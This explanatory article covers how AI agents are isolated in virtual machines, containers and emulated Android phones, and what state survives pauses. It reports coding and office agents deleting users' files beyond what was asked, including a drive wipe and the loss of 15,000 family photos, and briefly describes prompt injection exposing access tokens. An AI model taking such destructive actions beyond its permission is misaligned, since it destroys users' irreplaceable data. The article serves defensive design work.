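# Virtual computers and emulated Android phones for AI agents: isolation, persistence and the containment of errors

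## What it means to give an agent its own machine

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. The action might be a shell command, an edit to a file, a click on a web page or a tap on a phone's screen, and it has to take effect on some machine. In the simplest arrangement that machine is the user's own laptop, so the agent works among the user's files, saved passwords and programs. The alternative is to give the agent a separate machine, which is usually virtual but can be a real computer. Developers tend to call it a sandbox either way. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists twenty-one sandboxes for agents alongside a new one, and most of them appeared within about a year.

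Giving an agent its own machine is a response to two worries, prompt injection and plain error. In prompt injection, an agent reads text in a page, message or file and wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) also lists "benign failure" among the dangers, in which the model's own mistake or a feedback loop causes harm without an attack.

### The loop, and where its parts run

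*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as a short algorithm. The program that runs it, the harness, waits for an event such as a user message or a timer. It then assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory, the session history, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The harness sends this list of messages to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a tool call (a structured request to run a named program with certain arguments), the harness runs the program, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a fixed number of rounds. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, which requires at least one call to a weather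 service and another to write the file.

The model only takes in text and gives out text, and it usually runs in its provider's data centre. The harness may run on the user's laptop, on a server or inside the sandbox. The execution environment is the machine, real or virtual, on which the actions take effect, such as creating a spreadsheet or deleting a folder by mistake.

"Where does the agent run?" therefore has three answers, and moving one part does not move the others. If both the harness and a virtual machine containing the execution environment are on a laptop, the agent stops when the lid closes. Moving the harness to a server does not protect the laptop's files if the harness still sends commands back to the laptop.

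*Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a hosted service for long-running agents, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April. In the first version, the harness, the session log and the execution environment shared one container (a group of processes with a restricted view of the system). If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could hardly look inside to find out why, because the container often held user data. Code that the model wrote also ran next to the user's access tokens, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment.

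Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container dies, the tool call fails and the model can request a new container. Sessions that don't need a container no longer wait for one to start, so the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60 percent.

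### Three promises

People who give an agent its own machine expect the machine to keep the agent apart from the user's operating system, to let work continue while the user's laptop or phone is off, and to confine mistakes to an environment the user can throw away.

Any of these can hold without the others. An agent in a virtual machine on a laptop, with the user's documents folder connected to it, has only separation. Its commands cannot touch the laptop's operating system, but shutting the laptop down stops the work, and any file the agent deletes from the documents folder is permanently deleted. An agent logged in as the user on an office desktop that stays on all night can keep working while the user's laptop is shut, but it has neither separation nor confinement. Confinement alone is the least familiar case. One goal of *Sandlock* (2026), a design for restricting ordinary Linux processes,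 is to capture every change to files, show a preview, and then either commit or discard all the changes. The agent's code would still run on the user's own operating system and stop when that system stops, but a botched edit could be discarded.

Giving an agent a separate machine does not by itself confine it. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries of a sandbox. The southern boundary lies between the sandbox and the host, the real machine it runs on, and protects the host's files and programs. The northern boundary lies between the sandbox and everything else, including the internet. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft, and outsiders from the agent. A virtual machine provides most of the southern boundary by design, but someone has to write rules about network traffic for the northern one.

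Podala Narasimha, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison and a rule that Meta published for agents, writes that serious harm typically requires one session to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outward or change something. An agent can have all three even inside the strongest virtual machine available.

### Kinds of boundary, and what they cost

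The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory, devices and the network, and programs request them through system calls. How well a boundary isolates an agent depends mostly on whether those calls go to the host's kernel or to a separate kernel in the guest, the isolated system that runs on the host.

At the weak end, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, restricted by a policy. macOS has Seatbelt for this, and Linux has Landlock. The host's kernel handles every call and refuses those the policy forbids, so a kernel flaw that a permitted call can reach exposes the whole computer to the agent. The advantage is low overhead. *Sandlock* aims for start-up in under 10 ms and near-native speed (both are design goals, not measurements), and argues that heavier machinery is out of proportion to a Python call that lasts 50 ms. Whether Seatbelt isolates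 less well than a small virtual machine depends on the attack, however. Prasakis holds that containers do isolate less well, but declines to say the same of Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but has that kernel enforce its policy.

A container gives its processes their own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and caps their memory and processor time, but it still uses the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for making one. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes containers as giving code direct access to some kernel functions and denying it others. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a container that blocks calls for safety risks breaking the software inside it. A single kernel vulnerability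 is enough for code to escape the container, and on a shared server this exposes the other containers as well as the host. But containers need no second kernel in memory and start fast. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports a start time of 381 ms for Docker.

gVisor, from Google, puts a substitute kernel in front of the host's. It is an ordinary program (a "user-space" kernel) that intercepts the container's system calls and services them itself, so the agent's code touches much less of the real kernel. An attacker would have to get through gVisor before exploiting a flaw in the host's kernel, although Moore and Zenla object that a shared kernel still lies underneath. No second operating system has to boot, so start-up should stay near that of a plain container, and the cost falls on the calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running behind gVisor,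 puts it at 2 to 5 ms for each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent on sequential file reads. Next to the 500 to 3,000 ms that the model takes to respond, this hardly matters. It may matter more to an agent that compiles software all day, because build tools make many system calls and some depend on their finer details.

Kata Containers runs a container inside a lightweight virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, helped by features built into the processor, isolates the VM (the guest) from the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel gains control of only the guest. Reaching the host takes a further flaw, in the hypervisor or in the program that simulates the guest's devices. Containers start more slowly this way because a kernel has to boot first. Moore and Zenla, whose employer Edera makes a rival VM-based system, report that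 their own product adds 740 ms to Docker's startup time of 381 ms. Their goal was to add no more than one second, which they considered an improvement on other VM-based systems.

Memory is harder to size in such a VM. *ParaCell* (2026) sampled the memory use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a second during programming tasks and found it bursty. A VM sized for the peaks wastes memory the rest of the time, and growing one on demand is slow. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 80 ms to add a processor or memory to a running VM.

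Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services wrote for its Lambda computing service, creates microVMs, VMs with very few simulated devices. The version that Agache and colleagues describe has about 50,000 lines of code and gives a guest disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, a standard program for running full VMs, had over 1.4 million lines and more than 40 devices. As with Kata, the guest's kernel answers the agent's calls, and a flaw in that kernel exposes the guest. An attacker who has taken over the guest then has far less code to attack than under QEMU.

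In 2020 a Firecracker guest started running application code in under 125 ms and used about 3 MB of extra memory, compared with about 131 MB of overhead for QEMU. Disk access was slow, at around 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000, but Amazon's engineers expected to remove that limit. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured average cold starts of 94 and 96 ms for two test functions, and 30 to 31 ms with Firecracker configured in advance. Its guests were probably unikernels, which combine one program and a minimal kernel in a single unit, so these results do not show that Firecracker boots Linux faster than it did in 2020. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs agents in Firecracker, reports boot times "in the low hundreds of milliseconds".

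A full VM simulates a complete computer. QEMU offers video, sound and USB, while Firecracker, a microVM, has none of these and could not boot Windows without significant changes. As in a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles system calls, so a flaw in that kernel exposes only the guest. A full VM therefore isolates no better than a microVM, and arguably a little worse, because it has much more code at the boundary with the host. Its advantage is compatibility, but it takes longer to start. Agache and colleagues give seconds as typical, and in their tests the stock Ubuntu kernel needed an extra 900 ms, partly because it searched for old hardware that was not there.

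Even here, isolation still depends partly on the host's kernel. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that lets the kernel act as a hypervisor, and QEMU and Kata commonly do too. Moore and Zenla point out that one must therefore trust the whole Linux kernel, and they cite attacks on Kata and Firecracker that exploit the way operations are forwarded to the host. They sell a competing product, but their objection is sound, though limited.

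The milliseconds a sandbox adds are usually small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model. *Airlock* (2026) tested its sandbox with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The average local tool call went from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds, with no change for disk-heavy tasks and a 39 percent increase for network-heavy ones. Calls to the model took over 70 percent of the total time with or without the sandbox.

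Downloads are a bigger problem. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python packages on a host with none of the necessary files stored. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to fetch and unpack the packages.

Sandboxes also hold memory while they wait for a model running elsewhere. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that reclaiming memory from waiting Firecracker microVMs let the work finish three to four times sooner than reserving memory for each agent throughout. It also reports that, on hosts with 8 to 16 GB, an eager approach that did nothing to save memory succeeded in only 20 to 70 percent of attempts.

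### A phone as a virtual machine

An Android emulator is a program that runs a complete Android system as a virtual device on an ordinary computer. It is a full VM because the guest has its own kernel, Android's version of Linux, and the emulator simulates the screen, touch input and sensors that apps expect of a phone. Firecracker's short list of virtual devices does not include these. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Android kernel could reach every app and account on the virtual phone, but would have to cross another boundary to reach the host.

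An emulated Android phone receives the agent's actions as taps, text and developer commands, but the agent's loop stays the same. Anthropic lists a phone, a container and a Pokémon emulator among the things its harness could connect to. QEMU's figures are a better guide to the phone's overhead than Firecracker's, but they probably understate it, because the guests in the 2020 tests ran little more than a bare kernel.

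### Disk images, shared folders and snapshots

Whether an agent's mistakes can be discarded depends more on where the files are stored than on the kernel. A disk image is a single file on the host that holds the entire contents of a guest's disk. Any changes the agent makes to that disk are stored in this file, so deleting it also removes any damage the agent did to the disk.

A shared folder is a directory on the host that the guest can also open. The host and guest use the same copy of each file, so an agent that writes to the folder changes the user's real files. Agache and colleagues left shared folders out of Firecracker because file-system code is large and complex, and giving the guest only a raw disk keeps much of the host's kernel out of its reach.

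A snapshot saves the state of a machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, so that the machine can return to it later. If the snapshot includes memory, programs resume where they left off. Snapshots also let a machine start quickly. Sivaraman and colleagues saved sandboxes after the Python packages had loaded and found that restoring one took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, or roughly 0.63 seconds for a 100 MB snapshot.

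Segarra and colleagues point out that every machine restored from the same snapshot starts with the same internal source of randomness. Encryption depends on this source, so the guest has to renew it. A snapshot that contains one customer's code, or traces left by running it, is also unsafe to reuse for another customer.

Restoring a snapshot only reverses changes inside the machine. Going back to yesterday's state recovers a file since deleted from the guest's disk, but it doesn't recall an email that the agent sent this morning. Products also differ widely in what they save when a machine stops and in how it resumes.

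### Four questions to ask of any such machine

1. **Whose kernel is it?** If it is the host's, one flaw may be enough to reach everything on the host. If it is the guest's, an attacker needs at least one more.

2. **What of the user's is connected to it?** Shared folders count, and so do logged-in accounts, access tokens and a browser's saved sessions. The agent's mistakes in any of these happen to the real thing, however good the isolation.

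3. **What may leave it?** Outgoing traffic is everything the machine sends over the network, and stolen data usually leaves that way. Podala Narasimha recommends forbidding all of it at first and then allowing named destinations; many agents, however, need the open web to be of any use.

4. **What survives when it stops?** It may be the disk, the memory, only the session's log, or nothing. A machine that keeps everything preserves a half-finished job, and it preserves a malicious file or a planted instruction just as faithfully.

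## A virtual machine on the user's own computer: SideKernel and Claude Cowork

The quickest way to give an agent its own machine is to start a virtual one on the user's computer. The user doesn't have to rent anything, and the files the agent needs are already there. SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents on the Mac, works this way, and so did Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in its first months. In both designs, the agent's commands run under a separate Linux kernel, behind a hypervisor. To be useful, the agent also needs access to the user's work, so both designs let it write to a folder of the user's real files. Most of the damage an agent can do by mistake happens in that folder.

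### How SideKernel works

Prasakis, who built SideKernel for a practicum at Georgia Tech, treats the agent as the attacker. The design assumes that the agent controls everything inside the guest, whether a malicious web page misled it or the model made a bad decision on its own. The VM is meant to protect the Mac's running system and every file the user has not shared.

The user starts SideKernel by typing `sidekernel` in a project folder in the terminal. A program on the Mac, built on Apple's Virtualization framework, boots a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project, with Ubuntu's files on top. The first process in the guest then connects the project folder through VirtioFS, a protocol for sharing a host's folders with a virtual machine. Claude Code comes preinstalled. Every start creates a fresh microVM, but the user can type `save` to keep installed packages in later ones.

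The agent can read, edit or destroy anything in the shared folder. Prasakis lists this among the risks he accepts, and argues that users expect it because Claude Code has the same access when it runs directly on the Mac. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it runs a command called `sk-drop` with the file's path, and the user is asked to approve the transfer in a dialog on the Mac.

SideKernel protects the user's Claude login better. A small proxy on the Mac adds the credentials to the agent's requests after the requests leave the guest. The credentials are inside the guest only if the user first logs in there, and SideKernel then moves them to the Mac's keychain and deletes them from the guest.

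The network is open unless the user closes it. A command called `sk-net` blocks all outgoing traffic except to Anthropic's service, which Claude needs to run, and lifting the block requires the user's approval. SideKernel can't allow a chosen list of other sites, and it keeps no record of the sites the agent has contacted. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. This makes it easier for a developer to test a web server, but a hostile agent could use it to offer the Mac a malicious service, and Prasakis accepts that risk too.

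Prasakis reports no start-up time, memory use or slowdown, so SideKernel's overhead is unknown. Firecracker's figures don't apply, because SideKernel uses different software to run its guests. He instead ran 23 yes-or-no tests of convenience, such as whether an image pastes from the Mac's clipboard into the agent's session or an installed package survives a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source rival, each passed 19. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them, and he names this as a source of bias. He also notes that the implementation has had no formal security review, so the case for its safety depends on the architecture.

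### How many people use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out why people avoid sandboxes. He recruited 80 respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and a Georgia Tech course forum and Slack channels. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38.2 percent) were running their agent in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done it.

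The sample is small and made up of people who were easy for Prasakis to reach, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he thinks real adoption is probably much lower. But the survey may also undercount isolation, because 7 of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the sandboxing built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 people, or just under half, had some isolation. Not all of that isolation comes from virtual machines, because seven of the 26 current sandbox users named nono, which restricts ordinary processes and leaves them on the host's kernel.

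The 35 could give several reasons for never using a sandbox:

| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Knew of no good options | 11 |
| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| Agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Effort mattered more to those who had tried a sandbox. Six of the seven who gave up said the security benefit had not been worth the effort. Among all 33 current and former users, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch, eight about networking and seven about sharing files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow, although much of the engineering literature concentrates on speed.

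### How Claude Cowork works

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on its Max plan, and brought it to Windows in February. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes how the user gives Claude access to a folder and assigns it a task, such as sorting downloads or turning screenshots into an expense spreadsheet. Claude then reads, edits and creates files in that folder.

The intended users are office workers, and the isolation was designed with them in mind. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it wrote a file or ran a command, which assumes the user can read commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that people who don't know the shell can't judge its commands, so the isolation can't rely on their judgment.

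The first version therefore put the whole agent, including its loop, in a full VM. It used Apple's Virtualization framework on the Mac and Microsoft's hypervisor on Windows. The guest could access only the host files in the folder that the user had chosen and in a folder named `.claude`. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

With this design, Cowork was unusable if the VM failed to start, and Claude could not even help find the problem. Anthropic's engineers moved the loop out of the VM and left code execution inside. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, shell commands and any code that Claude writes in local sessions run in the VM, while Claude's ordinary file reads and writes happen directly on the user's computer, where the app's own permission checks limit them to the connected folders.

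So when Claude edits a document with its file tools, no hypervisor separates it from the document. Anthropic says the change reduced security only slightly, because the VM still confines the code the agent runs. That seems right for the operating system. The documents are at no greater risk either, because Claude could already write to them from inside the VM.

Cowork can write to any folder the user attaches. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, which covers a business version of the same app, says the agent can read and write everything in an attached folder that the user's own account can reach. With no folder attached, the agent can write only to scratch space inside its sandbox. Administrators can limit which folders people may attach.

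Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or as writable but protected from deletion. Protection from deletion is useful but incomplete, because an agent that can write to a file can still erase its contents.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude can permanently delete files in connected folders, though by default it must ask first. That safeguard does not cover "computer use", a feature in which Claude clicks and types on the user's own screen. This feature runs without a sandbox, and Claude can change or delete files outside the connected folders through the apps the user approves.

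### Agents that deleted real files

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent tried and failed to create a folder, then moved his files to it one by one as though it existed. A move command whose destination doesn't exist can rename the file to the destination's name, and the next file moved there replaces it. In this account, all but one of the files disappeared this way, without a delete command, and attempts to undo the moves reportedly failed.

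Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, caused a larger loss that November. A user known as Tassos M. asked it to clear a project's cache. The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* page records that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. He could not recover the files, but most were already backed up on another drive, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025).

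Both of these agents had direct access to the user's files, and Cowork's VM did not prevent it from deleting a family's photographs. Shortly after the launch, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua, Davidov gave the agent permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, but it then deleted a folder of family photos, apparently while trying to rename it. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the loss at more than 15,000 photos from 15 years. The agent had deleted them through the terminal, which bypasses the Mac's Trash, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff eventually helped Davidov restore the photos from iCloud Drive.

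All three cases rest on the users' own reports. In a more recent post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, a user describes Antigravity wiping the main drive of a Windows laptop in July 2026. This account is also unconfirmed.

In Davidov's case, the photos were lost because they were stored where the agent had permission to make changes, and they were recovered from another copy in iCloud. Nothing suggests that the agent escaped the VM or damaged the Mac's operating system.

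### One mistaken command, four arrangements

*Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which makes Docker Sandboxes, describes a mistake that makes a good test case. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or using the Trash. In a Unix shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead.

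Suppose a programmer's home folder contains 200,000 files, including photos, tax returns and several projects. The agent is working on one project, `shop`, which has 900 files, and it makes the same mistake.

| Where the agent works | What the command deletes | Real files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the laptop | The real home folder | Up to 200,000 |
| In a VM, with the real home folder shared for writing as the guest's home | The real home folder, through the share | Up to 200,000 |
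| In a VM, with only `shop` shared, inside the guest's home | The guest's disposable home folder and the real `shop` | 900 |
| In a VM, on a copy of `shop` whose changes the user reviews | The guest's disposable home folder and the copy | None |

By default, when `rm` deletes files in a shared folder, the guest's kernel passes each deletion through the share, and software on the host deletes the real file. All three VMs use the same hypervisor, and it works correctly in each, but the loss ranges from nothing to the whole home folder. A stronger hypervisor or a snapshot of the guest would not have saved any of the lost files.

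The VM still keeps the command from reaching anything on the laptop that the user has not shared, so the size of the loss depends on what the user shares. If the agent had instead worked on a copy of `shop` directly on the laptop, the tilde would have stood for the user's real home folder.

SideKernel shares whichever folder the user starts it from. A user who types `sidekernel` in the home folder therefore risks all their files, rather than just the 900 in `shop`. Cowork users make a similar decision when they choose which folder to connect. Davidov's task was to tidy a desktop, so the agent needed access to whatever was on it.

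### Working on a copy

In the safest of the four arrangements, a program copies the project to the guest's disk and the agent works there. When the agent finishes, the program compares the copy with the original and lists every file the agent added, changed or deleted. The real folder on the host stays unchanged until the user accepts the changes. After the mistaken command, the list would show 900 deletions. The user would reject them and lose only the agent's work since the last accepted change.

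Programmers already have most of this in git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* explains that the desktop version of Claude Code displays each change and relies on git for undoing changes. But git can restore only the versions that someone has saved in it. It normally keeps them in a hidden folder inside the project, and running `rm -rf` on the project deletes that folder too. The agent therefore needs a separate clone, or the user needs another copy of the history somewhere the agent can't change it.

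The usual complaint is that this arrangement takes too much work. A large folder takes time and space to copy. Changes to photos and spreadsheets are harder to compare than changes to code, which can be checked fairly easily line by line. People also tire of checking. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of its permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Users could easily become just as inattentive when reviewing a long list of changed files.

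Prasakis largely concedes this complaint. He denies access by default only selectively, so that people will use the sandbox, and the agent therefore gets the real project folder. Anthropic answers that a firm boundary saves effort, because an agent inside one can work without constant approvals. After Claude Code gained a sandbox that blocks network access by default and confines writing to the project folder, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. To protect files, Anthropic advises Cowork users to set up a dedicated working folder and back up anything important, which gives them a copy but no review of the agent's changes.

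The 84 percent figure counts prompts, and neither Prasakis nor Anthropic reports how long people take to review a finished set of changes or how many mistakes they catch. Still, review has an advantage over prompts because it shows the user what the agent did rather than what it intends to do. Davidov approved the deletion of temporary files and lost his family's photos, but 15,000 missing photos would have been hard to overlook in a list of changes.

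Copying need not take much disk space either, since the Mac's file system can clone a file without using extra space until one of the two versions changes. The complaint about effort therefore looks weak for mass deletions and overwritten files, but it is much stronger for a wrong figure in one spreadsheet cell, which a tired reviewer may well miss.

### When the laptop sleeps

Even a well-configured local VM stops when the laptop goes to sleep, so a six-hour task requires the laptop to stay awake for all six hours.

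Anthropic has largely moved Cowork off the user's computer. The first remote sessions, which continue with the laptop closed, became available on July 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Since October 6, new tasks on the individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Users on these plans can't switch back, according to *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Local sessions remain for tasks these users had already started and for organisations with existing desktop installations.

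A cloud session fetches copies of files as it needs them, but it can also change the originals in folders the user has connected, through the desktop app. This access lasts only while the app is open and the computer is awake. While the computer is asleep, the agent can keep working on the copies it has already fetched, but it can't read or change anything on the computer.

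## Cloud machines that stop and resume: Claude Code in the cloud and Instinct

Some people keep their laptop awake for a long task. AI Engineer, which runs developer conferences, describes a 2026 talk in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an infrastructure engineer at OpenAI, pointed to a picture of a laptop with its lid held open to keep its agents running. The alternative is to put the harness, the files and the execution environment in a data centre.

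An agent may wait hours for its user to answer a question, while its idle machine takes up memory that another customer could use. Providers therefore stop idle machines and restart or replace them when there is work again. Whether the agent can continue where it left off depends on what the provider saved.

Claude Code's cloud version and Instinct, a personal assistant that people contact by text message, both run on cloud machines that can stop and resume. Much of the detail here comes from one outside developer who inspected both systems from within in September 2026. The developer could see only what is visible inside the virtual machine, and either company may have changed its system since. Documentation from Anthropic and from E2B, which rents out the kind of machine the developer found under Instinct, confirms some of the findings.

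### From the message to the first command

A Claude Code session in the cloud begins when the user sends a task from a browser, phone or terminal. Anthropic then starts a virtual machine, which the developer identified as a Firecracker microVM. Its first process was running after about 430 milliseconds.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* confirms that every session gets a fresh VM with roughly 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, but it doesn't mention Firecracker. Anthropic plausibly uses Firecracker for these VMs, since AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a separate arrangement in which a customer runs Claude's tool calls in Firecracker microVMs, one for each session. That arrangement doesn't prove that Anthropic's own machines use it.

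The developer found one writable disk attached alongside several read-only ones. Providers usually split disks this way to save storage. Many guests can share one read-only copy of the operating system and its tools, so the provider has to store only each session's changes separately.

The harness, here the Claude Code program itself, was ready after about 6.4 seconds, about six of them after the machine had started. Some of that time probably goes to fetching a copy of the user's repository (the project's files and their history) from GitHub, which the VM also has to do, according to Anthropic's documentation.

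It may also have to run a setup script, a list of commands that installs whatever else the project needs. Anthropic runs the script once, takes a snapshot of the disk, and starts later sessions from that snapshot. Installed packages carry over, but a database that the script started will not be running, because the snapshot contains no running programs. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot after roughly seven days, or sooner if the user changes the script or the list of permitted network hosts.

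Once the harness is running, it calls the model over the network and carries out the actions the model chooses in the same VM. In the AWS arrangement, Anthropic runs the loop. A program in the microVM receives each tool call, runs it in the `/workspace` folder and sends back the result.

Neither loop involves the user's laptop. Anthropic says cloud sessions continue when the user disconnects. Remote Control, by contrast, lets the user steer a session on their own computer from a phone. The work stops if the session on the computer closes, even though using the phone makes it feel like a cloud session.

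The cloud VM also lacks anything that exists only on the laptop. It copies the project from GitHub, so it misses changes the user has not yet pushed (uploaded) there. If a project isn't connected to GitHub, the terminal program can upload a copy directly, including uncommitted changes to files that git tracks. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* gives a limit of 100 MB for this copy. If the copy is larger, the program tries smaller versions with less of the history.

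### When the session goes idle

After a period of inactivity, Anthropic stops the session and reclaims its VM. If the user reopens the session, Anthropic provides a new VM and restores the conversation, but not commands or helper agents that were still running in the background.

The developer found that the writable disk is kept. Anthropic does not document whether this is so. According to its documentation, resuming a session never reruns the setup script, which is consistent with the new VM receiving the old disk, but also with it starting from the environment's snapshot, which already contains the script's results. Users therefore have one developer's observation, and no promise from Anthropic, that files stored only on the session's disk will survive.

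### Instinct's rented machine

Instinct books travel, buys tickets, cancels subscriptions and sends emails. According to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*, the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology makes it, and it is available only by invitation. Users reach it by text, WhatsApp or phone call. Its makers trained its model to operate a phone and a computer as a person would, so it can use services that have no programming interface. It therefore needs a computer to operate, and the user's phone may well be in a pocket with the screen off.

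The developer found that this computer is a virtual machine rented from E2B, a company that supplies short-lived machines for agents. E2B's documentation doesn't mention Instinct, so it shows what a rented machine can do but not which options Spear Street chose.

By default, when a customer pauses a machine, E2B saves both its disk and its memory. Pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, so a machine with 8 GiB would need around 32 seconds. Resuming takes about one second. E2B keeps the paused machine until the customer deletes it. It can also wake the machine when network traffic arrives, which would suit an assistant that spends most of the day waiting for a text.

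E2B gives every machine a time limit and destroys the machine when the limit runs out, unless the customer has chosen to pause it instead. A machine can also run continuously for at most one hour on the cheaper Hobby tier and 24 hours on the Pro tier. Pausing resets the continuous-running limit, so a three-hour job on the Hobby tier needs at least two pauses.

E2B's one second and Claude Code's 6.4 seconds measure different things. E2B's figure is the time to resume a paused machine whose programs were already running before the pause, while Claude Code's is the time for a machine to start and its harness to load. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* points out that vendors often blur the difference between the time to create a new machine and the time to resume a paused one, and that a platform can be fast at one and slow at the other.

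### Four kinds of state

An agent's progress is spread over four kinds of state:

- **Running processes** are programs in the middle of their work, such as a test run or a web server.
- **Memory** contains the data those programs are using, such as a table that a Python program has loaded.
- **The disk** contains files, including installed software.
- **The conversation record** is the growing list of messages that the harness sends to the model in every round.

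E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* compares a full snapshot with one that saves only the disk. Adding the conversation record gives this:

| State | Provider keeps only the disk | Provider saves disk and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Lost; the machine reboots | Continue from the same point |
| Memory | Lost | Restored |
| Disk | Kept | Kept |
| Conversation record | Kept if stored on the disk or elsewhere | Kept if stored anywhere in the machine or elsewhere |

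The conversation record is safest outside the machine. FurtherAI, an E2B customer, describes this design in *From tool calling to true autonomy*. Its agent loop runs inside the rented machine, but its own servers store the state of each turn, so the record does not depend on the machine.

Even a full snapshot doesn't restore everything. Outside connections drop during a pause, so a half-finished download may fail when the machine resumes. Saved programs can also hold values that were correct only when the machine paused. tianpan.co's *The Warm Sandbox Pool* (2026) says that what a memory snapshot copies includes cached timestamps, machine identifiers and the state of encrypted connections. As with the shared source of randomness, this matters most when several machines start from one snapshot, which E2B offers as a single command called a fork.

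The same blog post argues that for sessions of several hours with data in memory that is slow to rebuild, saving memory matters more than anything else in the choice of platform. In *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj argues for persistent disks and efficient snapshots as the basis of reliable long-running work. Whether memory is worth saving probably depends on what it holds. A coding agent can restart a stopped web server in seconds, but losing a data analysis that took two hours to load is much worse, unless the program wrote its intermediate results to disk.

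### A three-hour task

Suppose a programmer asks a cloud agent to move a project to a new database library, which will take three hours, and closes the laptop after ten minutes. The agent keeps working because it runs on a machine in the cloud. An agent running on the laptop would have stopped when the laptop closed.

After 70 minutes, the agent pushes its finished changes to GitHub and starts a 60-minute test of them in the background. While the test runs, it edits twelve more files. At minute 90 it needs to know whether the project must still support the old database, so it asks the programmer, who is in a meeting. Twenty minutes later, the provider reclaims the idle machine, 40 minutes into the test.

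The programmer answers after lunch, and a machine starts again. What the agent has to repeat depends on what the provider saved:

| What the provider saved | The twelve edited files | The test | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Lost | Starts again | 20 minutes of editing, 40 of testing |
| Conversation and disk | Kept | Starts again | 40 minutes of testing |
| Conversation, disk and memory | Kept | Continues, with 20 minutes left | None |

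The changes the agent pushed at minute 70 are safe in all three cases because they are on GitHub. The twenty minutes of lost editing may be an overestimate, since the conversation record normally contains the text of each edit and the agent could quickly reapply the edits.

If the developer's observation is right, Claude Code belongs in the second row, but Anthropic promises only the first in its documentation. A cautious user would plan for the first row and tell the agent to push its work about every ten minutes, which would limit the loss to roughly ten minutes of editing.

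In the first two rows, the restored conversation still records that a test is running, although the process has gone. An agent that relies on this record could wait for a result that will never come, so after every resume it should first check which processes exist.

### Keeping the files apart from the machine

In August 2026, the network company Cloudflare released an early version of an agent runtime that avoids part of this problem by keeping the agent's files outside the machine that does the computing. According to Cloudflare's *Preview*, the files are in a virtual file system, a SQLite database that programs can use as if it were ordinary folders.

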